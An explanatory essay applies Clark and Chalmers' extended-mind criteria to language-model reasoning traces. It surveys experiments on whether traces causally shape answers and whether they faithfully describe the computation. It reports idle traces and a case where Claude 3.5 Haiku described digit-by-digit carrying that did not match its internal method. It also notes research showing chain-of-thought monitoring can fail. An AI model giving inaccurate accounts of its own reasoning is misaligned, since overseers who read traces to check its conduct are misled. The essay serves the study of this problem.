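# When a Language Model's Scratchpad Counts as Part of Its Reasoning

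## How a model uses a scratchpad, and where the criteria come from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When asked a question, it often writes out intermediate steps before it answers, sometimes a line or two and sometimes many pages. Researchers call the space for these steps a scratchpad. The text a model writes there on one occasion is its trace, which most of the literature calls a chain of thought. Users read traces to see how the model reached an answer, and safety researchers read them to watch for misconduct. Both groups tend to assume that the trace helped produce the answer and that it accurately describes how the model reached it. Either assumption can be false while the other is true.

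Philosophers had already asked a similar question about people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that someone with a failing memory who writes everything down and looks everything up has literally moved part of his memory onto paper. They listed the features of the notebook that make this so. The list is attractive for studying scratchpads because an experimenter can check for most of these features, such as whether the system ever acts without consulting the text. But Clark and Chalmers were writing about people, and how well their list applies to a model depends on what the model does with its own writing.

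### One token at a time

Before the network runs, a small program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network then runs once over the whole sequence of numbers, which is called a forward pass. This produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software can turn these scores into probabilities for the next token. A selection rule then picks one token. The rule may always take the highest score (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the next forward pass on the longer sequence.

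Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, divides this cycle into five operations: tokenise, forward, select, append and render. Rendering turns tokens back into characters on a screen. Later passes take in the history of tokens rather than these characters, and Boman uses the division to correct the common belief that a model reads back its own displayed text. A trace therefore affects the model only as a sequence of tokens.

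In a forward pass, each token position has a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack transforms these vectors in turn. Attention lets a position draw on the vectors of earlier positions, some more heavily than others, so a digit from two hundred tokens back can affect the next digit. The software stores the vectors that attention needs, called cached states, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A later pass can use these states to draw on the internal work done at an earlier position, as well as on the token there.

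The cache adds speed and no information. As Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out, the network would rebuild the same vectors from the tokens if someone deleted it. They write the whole loop as one line:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the network together with its selection rule, and $\oplus$ means "append". To illustrate the formula, they imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval the person may add one word to the board. The person would write down intermediate results, quite possibly in a private shorthand, and would do a lot of mental arithmetic without writing it down. An onlooker could easily misread the board. The analogy is right that the written words carry the process forward, but it slightly understates what the model keeps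 between passes, because each new pass also gets back the internal work behind the earlier words, either from the cache or by recomputation.

### Adding 29 and 57

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad for this kind of network in *Show Your Work*. They illustrated it with the sum 29 + 57, which takes two steps, the units and then the tens. They trained models to write out the schoolbook method in a compact notation, with one column to a line and the carry after the letter C.

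The model starts by copying out the problem with a carry of zero. For the units, a forward pass attends to the 9 and the 7 and gives a high probability to "6" as the finished digit. The selection rule picks it, and the software appends it. A couple of passes later the model writes "1" after the C, so the carry is now a token in the history like any other. The pass that produces the tens digit needs 2, 5 and the carried 1, all of which are on the line just above, where attention can reach them. That pass doesn't have to add 9 and 7 again. It yields "8", and the model closes the scratchpad and writes 86.

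The trace suggests that later passes use the written 1. But the question is still in the token history, so a pass could attend to the original 9 and 7, work out the carry again, and ignore the written 1. The trace would look the same either way. We can distinguish the two routes with an intervention that changes the written 1 to a 0, holds everything else fixed, and lets the model continue. The answer will be 76 if the later passes use the written carry, and 86 if they work from the question.

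Nye and colleagues wanted models to do better arithmetic and were not concerned with the status of the text. They suspected that large models did badly at long calculations because a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers however hard the question is. GPT-3, for example, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits when given only a handful of examples. They kept the same network but changed the task so that the model could use more passes on a hard problem. They also saw an advantage in letting the model store intermediate results as text. Committing to a definite token at each step should keep small numerical errors from building up, and a person could read the steps to find a mistake.

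The researchers trained models on sums of up to eight digits and then tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily with size. On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model with four worked examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%, and that of a smaller model fine-tuned on the task from 31.8% to 50.7%. Results on predicting the output of Python programs suggest that writing steps helps a model only once it can write them fairly well. With only 374 training problems, the model that answered directly solved 10.3% of the test problems and the scratchpad model 5.1%. After the researchers added about 17,000 machine-written programs to the training data, the scratchpad model rose to 17.3% and the direct one fell to 5.1%.

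In one control experiment, Nye and colleagues tested whether scratchpad models did better at addition because they wrote out the steps when answering, or merely because they had learned from worked steps in their training data. They took models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them to give the answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a worked step, so the gain seems to come largely from writing the steps when answering. This is decent evidence, though it covers only one task and models that are tiny by present standards.

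In these experiments, people had specified what the steps should look like. *Show Your Work* ends by proposing to drop that supervision and reward models only for correct answers. A few months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a few examples of worked reasoning in the prompt were enough to make a large model write its own steps, and the phrase "chain of thought" came into common use. Developers of today's reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a trace and an answer, an automatic check scores the answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) stress in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that the reward depends only on the final answer. It therefore does not directly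 require the trace to be useful or true.

### Otto, Inga and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

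Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, just as everyone would agree that Inga believed it before she recalled it. In their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and the notebook entry plays the same role for Otto that a memory plays for Inga. They reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook until he looks it up, because by the same reasoning Inga would believe only that the address is in her memory until she recalls it. Nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum that way, and they think the extra step is equally pointless for Otto.

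This verdict rests on a principle stated earlier in the paper and now called the "parity principle". Under this principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if, while the person works on a task, it functions as a process that we would readily count as part of their thinking if it went on inside the head. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, restates the principle and adds that the part of the world belongs to the cognitive process "for that time". The addition suits a trace rather well, since a trace belongs to one occasion.

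Near the end of the paper, Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make the word "belief" fit, so that not everything a person consults counts. Clark later gave a version with three features.

| Condition | Otto's notebook, in Clark and Chalmers | Restatement by Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The notebook is a constant in Otto's life; where its contents are relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it | The resource is reliably available and the person typically invokes it |
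| Availability | The information is directly available without difficulty | The person can get at the information easily, as and when required |
| Automatic endorsement | Otto automatically endorses what he retrieves | The person accepts it more or less automatically, with about the trust due to a clear memory |
| Prior endorsement | Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | No counterpart |

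The names in the left-hand column are labels for convenience, and they simplify the criteria slightly. "Constant" in the original covers both having the notebook to hand and using it, and Clark's version likewise puts "reliably available" and "typically invoked" into one criterion. A language model can meet the first condition without the second, because the trace is always in the token history but later passes may not use it.

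Clark and Chalmers themselves call the status of prior endorsement arguable, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed it. They say the other three conditions certainly matter. In a footnote, they add that prior endorsement and constancy would both make a person's history part of what it is to have a belief. They suggest either dropping this historical element or keeping it so long as present features matter most.

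Clark and Chalmers also do not draw a sharp line between what counts as a belief and what does not. As a case loses these features, the notion of belief applies to it less and less. If someone rarely acts without checking a Filofax, its contents are much like those of Otto's notebook. If the same person often answers "I don't know" without looking, the case is less clear. In between, there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the standards being used. In the later paper, Clark does judge some specific cases. Otto's notebook counts, and so would an implant in the brain, but a book in the library at home does not. Mobile access to Google fails the endorsement criterion because people do not generally accept search results automatically. Other people rarely count. The graded reading is more useful for experiments, because measurements of a model come as rates and effect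 sizes.

### Standing beliefs and running processes

This list applies awkwardly to a trace because all four features answer a question about standing belief. Otto is supposed to have his belief while the notebook is shut, as Inga has hers while she is asleep. For a carry digit, the question is instead whether writing and rereading the 1 was part of adding the numbers. The model uses the 1 within a few passes or not at all, and once the answer is out, the digit normally has no further effect.

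Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, reach a similar view of Otto from an engineering perspective. They apply the 1998 features to language agents, which are models that act in repeated steps, and to the external databases where these agents store facts. They judge availability by speed relative to one step of reasoning. Looking something up on paper takes longer than a step of human thought, so they class Otto's notebook as long-term memory, not working memory. By contrast, a scratchpad sits in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can attend to at once, which is a bare model's working memory according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

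The first half of *The extended mind* deals with thinking that is under way, and it offers closer parallels to a scratchpad than Otto does. The main example is the computer game Tetris, in which falling shapes have to fit into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. Players press the button to place a shape, but also to find out whether it would fit, and in the second case the rotation is part of working out the answer. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same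 computation at the same point in the task, and Clark and Chalmers ask what besides the boundary of the skull could justify treating it differently. They state the parity principle in this context.

Their other examples are even closer to a model's use of a scratchpad. A person doing long multiplication with pen and paper does some operations in the head and others on the page. A philosopher who thinks best by writing develops her ideas as she goes. Both make marks during the task to help with the next step, as a model does with its carry digit. But a person also keeps a running memory between marks, so the paper supplements what is in the head. Levy and colleagues emphasise that in a language model only the tokens carry the state of the process from one pass to the next. If anything, this makes the model more dependent on its page than the person is.

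The condition of causal coupling comes from Clark and Chalmers's description of these running processes, and it is not on the list of four. The person and the external thing affect each other, and both play an active part in producing the behaviour. Removing the external part lowers performance, much as removing part of the brain would. Altering it while everything inside the head stays the same may change behaviour completely, as it does for Twin Otto, whose notebook has the wrong street. Researchers could run much the same tests on a trace by deleting or editing it and seeing what happens to the answer.

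The four criteria are still useful when the subject is a process. Some of them also have support in the first half of the paper, where Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognition must be portable. They conclude that external resources have to be reliably coupled, meaning generally there when the person needs them. This is close to the criterion of availability, and fairly close to that of habitual use. They add that a temporary link can be enough. If people could plug a module for extra short-term memory into the brain, its work would be cognitive for as long as it was plugged in. Endorsement is harder to place, because nothing in the discussion of Tetris or multiplication corresponds to it directly. The nearest thing is probably the way a person doing a sum on paper adds in the carry as written, without reworking the previous column to check it. That extension of the idea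 goes beyond the 1998 paper and deserves less confidence than the others.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers compares traces to people thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning as it happens. He also warns that traces are often inaccurate and very likely incomplete reflections of what goes on inside the model, and that if a system does not reason by means of such text, any chain of thought extracted from it will play no role in the system.

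### Doing the work and describing it

Chalmers's warning concerns two distinct properties, integration and faithfulness. Integration is how much a trace contributes to producing the answer. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace, read as a description, matches what the model computed. Swapping a carry digit tests integration but cannot establish faithfulness, because a token can affect later passes without representing what a human reader takes it to mean.

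Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap with a simple function in place of a language model. The function computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, using a fixed formula that derives each number from all those before it. It adds ten to each number before writing it down, so the page reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. On every call, it subtracts ten from the numbers already on the page, applies the formula, and adds ten to the result. At the end, it subtracts ten from the last number and reports 42. Integration is very high because every number on the page affects the answer. If the 24 were changed to 25 before the last number was computed, for example, the function would use 15 instead of 14 and report 44. Yet a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about every one of them.

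In the reverse case, the network might solve 29 + 57 internally by adding the units, carrying the one, and adding the tens, so that it has 86 before it writes any steps. It then writes out the carrying method correctly but takes its answer from the internal work. The trace accurately describes what the model computed but has no effect on the answer, which would still be 86 if the written carry digit were changed. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a formal counterpart to this lack of effect, called skip-step reasoning, in which the final answer depends only on the question, whatever the intermediate step. Checking that the written steps are correct and consistent with one another will not reveal skip-step reasoning.

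Many researchers would not call that second trace faithful, because their definitions of faithfulness require causal use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*: the steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must causally depend on them, they must disclose every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) set three in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, for a prompt $P$, a trace $C$ and an answer $A$: the trace should leave little uncertainty about the answer (low $H(A \mid C)$), the prompt should add almost no information about the answer once the trace is known ($I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$), and changing the trace should change the answer. Such definitions suit someone deciding whether it is safe to rely on a trace, since failing any condition is a reason not to. They are less useful for deciding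 whether the trace is part of the reasoning, because a low overall score does not show which property is missing. Jia and colleagues note that their conditions are logically independent, and that an answer can depend on a trace that omits something important in the prompt.

Only experiments can show how often each mismatch occurs. In the reverse case, it is much easier to show that a trace is idle than that it is a true description. Idle traces certainly exist. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers, and measured how much the probability of its final answer shifted when they cut the trace short. On 19 of the tasks this dependence fell during training, and on 18 it ended close to zero. They did not measure whether any of the idle traces still described the model's computation correctly. A trace that gives a correct and sensible-looking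 method is weak evidence that the model used that method. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, while it added 36 and 59. The model combined a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size with separate machinery for addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

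## Availability of the written text to later steps

Clark and Chalmers require information to be "directly available without difficulty," but only in most of the situations where it would be useful. They admit that Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, and reply that Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep.

Applying this to a trace requires conditions that an experimenter can check. A reasonable adaptation, which goes beyond the 1998 paper, has three. The trace must be in the context window when a later forward pass runs. That pass must be able to attend to the trace, which isn't guaranteed, because some models attend only to recent text and some software discards old cached states to save memory. And the pass must actually attend to it. The third condition is the most debatable, since a notebook can be available on a day when its owner never opens it. But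 "available" would mean very little for a trace that no later pass attended to, and researchers can measure attention.

*Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) explains that generating each new token involves access to the stored vectors of all the previous ones, so an ordinary model keeps its whole trace available within a single answer. When earlier text is unavailable to later steps, the cause is usually a developer's decision about memory, cost or security.

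### Where earlier reasoning drops out

Until recently, developers usually deleted a model's reasoning between turns of a conversation. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, as it stood in August 2025, described an interface that automatically removed reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covered GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, likewise described reasoning tokens as "discarded" between turns. Under these rules, a model asked to explain its last answer could not consult the reasoning trace behind it and had to construct an explanation from the visible conversation alone.

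With the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI began passing available reasoning from earlier turns back to the model by default. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar arrangement for newer Claude models, which can use earlier reasoning if the developer's software sends it back unchanged. But OpenAI removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another family of models, to a weaker model or to another organisation, partly to stop others from training their own models on it. In Anthropic's system, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote, so Opus answers without it if a conversation switches from Fable to Opus. If the conversation switches back, Fable can read it again. This is much like Otto being without his notebook in the shower, whereas the older practice was closer to tearing out the page.

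These deletions matter less to whether a trace counts as part of the reasoning than they may seem to, because a trace helps produce one answer and most deletions happen after that answer is given. Deletion is riskier when the model pauses to use a tool, such as a search engine, and then continues reasoning. For gpt-oss, a model that developers can run themselves, OpenAI's instructions in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* are to keep the reasoning across tool calls and drop it once the model has given its final answer, so the trace is kept for roughly as long as the process it belongs to.

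OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and shows users a summary of it, but the hidden tokens still occupy the model's context window. When a conversation grows too long, however, compaction replaces older material with a shorter item, and later passes have only what that item preserves of the trace. OpenAI describes its compaction item as carrying key reasoning forward but "not intended to be human-interpretable", and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similarly opaque one.

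Parts of a trace can even be replaced while the model is still producing its answer. *AbridgeKV* (2026) presents a method that compresses the cached states of a trace in blocks of 512 tokens and discards the originals, so later tokens attend to the compressed version. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop after each block of reasoning, write a short summary, and continue without the block. One of these models, Qwen3-32B, lost little accuracy, scoring 72.6% on the 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 75.2% for the unmodified model. Someone reading the full trace might not realise that most of it was unavailable to the model by the time it answered.

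A model can also miss a step that is still in its context. Khan and Lipizzi cite a 2024 study in which models missed facts in the middle of long contexts, though the study is old for this field and is only indirect evidence about how well a model finds steps in its own trace. Khan and Lipizzi's own experiments show a simpler failure, in which the facts were no longer in the context. When they gave four GPT-5-class models a context window too small for the conversation, the models recalled none of the five facts they needed. With a searchable memory store, the models recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average.

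### Machinery that reads the trace

Some research has looked for the parts of a network that read the text already written. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and weight earlier positions differently. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes 2024 work by Cabannes and colleagues, who found heads that concentrate on tokens the model has already generated and carry interim results forward from them. They called these iteration heads. In a counting task, for example, an iteration head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". Pan and colleagues compare the result to a recurrent network, an older design that passes a running state from each step to the next, except that here the state is written as text. They also report that Dutta and colleagues found heads in the early layers of Llama 2 that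 move information while the model works through multi-step queries.

The requirement that later passes actually read the trace is meaningful, because at least some networks have parts that specialise in doing so. But an attention head takes a cached state from an earlier position, which is not the same as the word a person sees there.

### The same words with different states

The cached state at each position depends on everything before it, including the question. The word "therefore" has the same token ID wherever it appears, but its cached states differ from one problem to the next. The cached states for a stretch of the trace can thus carry information that nobody could find by reading its words.

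Researchers can test for this by keeping the words the same and changing the states. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested an extreme case by putting rows of dots between a question, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and the answer. With enough dots, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, rose from 54% to about 72% on such questions. The dots are the same for every question, so anything they carry about a particular question must be in their cached states.

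To check that the model used those states, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on one question but replaced the cached states at the dots with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In a similar test on systems of equations, the model changed its answer 34.7% of the time but gave the other question's answer only 6.4% of the time, so most of the changes corrupted the answer rather than swapping it for the other one. Still, the rise of one specific answer in the ranking is hard to explain unless the states at the dots carried information about the question it came from. The researchers also decoded intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, from the dot positions, recovering 82–94%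 of them when another language model interpreted the decoded candidates.

Dots are a limiting case, and ordinary traces may correspond more closely to the model's internal computation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal vectors just before the position where the model wrote it. With dots, the values were spread across the whole row.

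The opposite test keeps real words but removes the context that shaped their cached states. Kontonis and colleagues did this with a model's summaries of its own reasoning. Normally, the model can attend to a block of reasoning while summarising it, and the summary's cached states remain after the block is removed. In the comparison, the software discarded those states after each summary and computed new ones from the prompt and the summaries alone. This left the summary's wording unchanged, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

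This is good evidence that the states carried useful information that the wording did not. The size of the drop is less certain, because the test has only 30 problems and the researchers ran them 64 times in the normal condition but only 8 times in the other. The model had also trained with states computed while the block was visible, so part of the drop may have come from using states of a kind it had not trained on.

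In a second experiment, the researchers hid a random five-digit passcode in a block of reasoning and trained a small network to read it from the states of the summary that followed. The summary's wording had nothing to do with the passcode, but the network got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. From the states of the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone, the network still got 26.7% right for an 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% for a 32-billion-parameter one. However, a model doesn't necessarily use the information that an outside network can read from its states. In *SCIT* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, researchers could decode variables from the model's states, but pushing the states in the decoded direction did not produce the intended answer.

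To test whether a detail in the prompt influences the answer by some route other than the trace, it isn't enough to add the detail and paste in a trace that the model wrote without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) explains why. The network processes the pasted words again with the detail in its context, so the internal states for those words can carry the detail to the answer even though the words never mention it. To hold the trace fixed, the researchers reused its cached states as well as its words, which meant they were studying the words together with the computation behind them rather than the words alone.

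### Solutions inside failed traces

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave school mathematics problems to two small models, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the internal vector from a single position in the reasoning trace over the one at the last position of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue without any of the trace's text. One of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% with a trace. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of the copied vectors led to the right answer, including most of the problems on which the written trace had gone wrong.

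The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers needed only one success per problem and tried every position in the trace at about half of the layers, which can easily mean over a thousand attempts. When they replaced the vectors behind successful transplants with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The model also wrote out new steps in many of the successful cases. It was right 62.5% of the time when a transplant made it write full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave a bare answer. Some of the vectors may therefore have led the model to work through the problem instead of supplying a solution.

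In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that a single transplant led to the right answer from an average of 17% of the trace positions they tested in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. They then used each question's successful and failed vectors to compute a direction, and turned the answer-only prompt's last vector in that direction. This raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 85%. With a written trace, LLaMA reached 69% and used about ten times as many tokens. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the vectors. The gain disappeared when they averaged the directions over a whole task, which suggests that the vectors hold something specific to each question. But the sorting may also have picked out vectors that happen to favour the right answer.

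The transplants show that useful information can be present at positions in a trace without the model using it well. In the failed traces, later passes could read those positions, but the model still got the answer wrong.

### Seventeen bits and Lucy's memory

A sampled token is a very narrow channel compared with the vectors inside the network. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, choosing one of them can convey at most

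$$\log_2 131{,}072 = 17 \text{ bits}$$

and it conveys less when some tokens are likelier than others, as they nearly always are. For comparison, a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, or nearly 4,000 times as much. Much of that space may be redundant, so the ratio describes storage and not usable information, but the gap is clearly large.

Cached states let later passes draw on far more than 17 bits from each position. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) leaves these states out when it describes written reasoning as forcing every intermediate step through this collapse into a token before the model can act on it again. However, attention in a given layer can draw only on what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached that layer. A result from near the top of the network is therefore available only to the top layers of later passes, and it can go through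 the whole network again only as a token.

Clark and Chalmers consider a similar worry about Otto, whose link to his notebook is poor compared with the probably high-bandwidth link between Inga's memory and the rest of her mind. They answer with the case of Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose biological memory has only a low-grade link to her central systems. Lucy may think less efficiently, but as long as she can retrieve the museum's address, she clearly believes that it is on 53rd Street. They would hesitate to say so only if she had to struggle for the information with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it.

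By this standard, the limited information in each token does not count against the trace as long as the next step gets what it needs. A carry in the addition of two numbers is either 0 or 1, which takes one bit. A random five-digit passcode takes only 16.6 bits. A half-formed plan may need many more, but the model can spread it over many tokens. The closest parallel to Lucy's struggle to remember is a model failing to find a step in a long context, which has little to do with how much information a token can hold.

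The bandwidth gap matters more to the question of what is available. Clark and Chalmers could treat the notebook and its words as one thing, because Otto gets nothing from the page except what is written there. A language model's later passes get both the words and the internal states at the same positions, which nobody can read on the screen. If the words are part of the reasoning, the case for including those states is at least as strong.

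### Availability as a latency budget

Khan and Lipizzi turn their speed criterion for working memory into a latency budget. A store inside the agent's own process answers in about 100 microseconds, a store across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, and a reasoning step takes about a second. Let $\beta$ be the largest share of the total time that memory may take up, $r$ the length of a reasoning step and $c$ the cost of one lookup. The number of lookups that the agent can afford per step is then

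$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

If an agent can spend 10% of each one-second step on memory, the fastest setup that Khan and Lipizzi measured allows about 950 lookups per step. With a networked store and a networked service to encode the queries, each lookup takes about 312 milliseconds and the agent can make only 0.36 lookups per step, so it has to ration them. In one experiment, Khan and Lipizzi fixed the time that an agent could spend on memory in each turn and varied only the delay. The agent took no redundant actions at in-process speed. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, no lookup fitted into the allowed time, and the agent took an average of 7.2 redundant actions out of 12.

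The budget is useful for comparing databases, but almost any trace in context would meet it, because attention to the trace is part of the forward pass and the model has no separate lookup to wait for. The proposal also fits Lucy a little awkwardly, since her memory might be too slow for a tight budget and she would still have her belief. Khan and Lipizzi could reply that their budget is a test for working memory, and that Lucy's address belongs in long-term memory along with Otto's.

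The researchers say that easy access is necessary but not sufficient. Their own agents wrote as many as 17 items to a fast store, then read from it only once per run and retrieved at most eight. Before the researchers added a filter for duplicates, every fact that an agent missed was in the store, but the single read had not retrieved it. Similarly, the idle traces that Yu and colleagues found were in context while the model answered, but made almost no difference. Almost any trace is available while the model is producing its answer, so availability is very weak evidence that the answer depended on the trace. Researchers have to remove the trace to test whether it did.

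## Reliance of the answer on the written steps

Clark and Chalmers describe reliance as a habit, since Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant. A reasoning model writes a trace before most hard answers because its developers trained it to, so the habit of writing one is very little evidence that the model relies on it. A test of reliance should check whether the model's answers regularly draw on what it wrote.

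Researchers have measured this in several ways. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy with a trace minus its accuracy when it has to answer at once. The settling point is the place in the trace after which the answer no longer changes. To find it, researchers cut the trace at different lengths, make the model answer each time, and look for the point from which every cut gives the final answer. Step necessity is the share of steps that change the answer when researchers delete them one at a time. For a trace of $n$ steps, it is

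$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_{-i} \neq y\,]$$

where $y$ is the answer after the whole trace and $y_{-i}$ is the answer with step $i$ missing. The bracket counts as 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.

These measures can disagree about the same trace. A current model has no accuracy gap on 29 + 57, because it can add two-digit numbers without written steps. But if it does write out the steps, it may take the tens digit from the written carry, in which case changing the carry would change the answer.

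### Four tests from 2023

Much of the later work builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) interfered with traces in four ways. They cut the trace short and made the model answer from what was left. They put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. They paraphrased the trace, in case its exact wording carried information that a reader would miss. They replaced the trace with a row of dots, to see whether extra forward passes would help without any written steps. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

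The dots didn't help and the paraphrases made little difference, so the benefit of a trace seemed to come from its content. How much the model used that content depended heavily on the task. Writing a trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On a set of logic questions, traces barely affected accuracy, yet cutting them short changed the answer more often than on any other set except the algebra problems. On most of the sets, the largest model relied on its trace less than a 13-billion-parameter one did.

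The result for dots has not held up in newer models. In the experiment by Brauer and colleagues, dots alone considerably raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy. A model that fails when it has to answer immediately may need more forward passes rather than written steps, so a careful measurement of the accuracy gap would include a condition with dots.

The mistake test is also harder to interpret than it first appeared, because a model may notice the error and correct it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) object more generally that an edit's effect depends on how the model interprets it, and they mostly prefer to cut traces short. But cutting a trace forces the model to answer at a point where it would have kept writing.

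### What a five-point gap leaves open

Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right when it has to answer at once and 90 right when it writes a trace first. The trace could have made the difference between right and wrong on as few as five questions or as many as 25. It could have corrected five wrong answers and left the other 95 alone, or corrected all 15 wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong, since 85 + 15 − 10 is also 90. Corrections and new errors probably offset each other in a similar way on the logic questions in the 2023 study, where traces changed answers without improving the score.

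We learn even less about the questions, at least 75 of them, that the model gets right both with and without the trace. The model may have the answer before it writes anything, so that the trace has no effect. Or it may use the trace when it has one and another method when it doesn't. Researchers could tell these apart by changing an intermediate result in each of those 75 traces. If 60 of the answers changed to match, the model would be using its trace on most of the questions, even though its accuracy with and without the trace differs by only five points.

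### Inga with a notebook

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ran into this difficulty in *ChatGPT, extended* and called it the redundancy problem. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about the philosophy of Clark, who co-wrote the 1998 paper. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, and split them into passages in a searchable database. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with instructions to use them and to answer as Andy Clark. Smart and colleagues wanted to know whether the database plays the same role for Digital Andy as the notebook does for Otto.

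They tried 20 questions with and without the database. With an ordinary prompt and no database, GPT-3.5 did not recognise Clark's term "wideware", and it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about Germanic names. When they left the database off but still told the model to impersonate Clark, it unexpectedly got both questions right, and some of its other answers were nearly as good as Digital Andy's. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned much of Clark's philosophy in training and needed only a cue to produce it. This cast doubt on the parallel with Otto, who has no second copy of the museum's address in his head.

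Smart and colleagues respond with a version of the story in which Inga, whose memory works well, also carries a notebook. She wants to go to the museum, looks up the address, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. She could have remembered the address, but this time she acts on the entry just as Otto acts on his, and Smart and colleagues see no good reason to treat the two cases differently. They make the same point about 777 × 999. Many people who use pen and paper for this multiplication could do it in their heads if they had to, but that doesn't mean they did it in their heads. They also asked Digital Andy about the puzzle and got an answer that matched their own, though they admit that it had only the same literature to draw on.

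If Inga looked up the address but disregarded it and went by memory, nothing would support the claim that her belief depended on the notebook. The case of Digital Andy likewise depends on whether GPT-3.5 uses the retrieved passages.

Their evidence that the model uses the retrieved information is fairly informal. The model still sometimes referred to this information, although it was prompted not to. It connected the "Dark Room Problem" to predictive processing, a theory of the brain prominent in Clark's work, only when it had the database. The clearest evidence comes from an example they discuss for another purpose. The model could identify Clark's cat, Lolo, only if the search had returned a paragraph that mentions her. Since the model couldn't get this fact anywhere else, a correct answer is good evidence that it used the paragraph.

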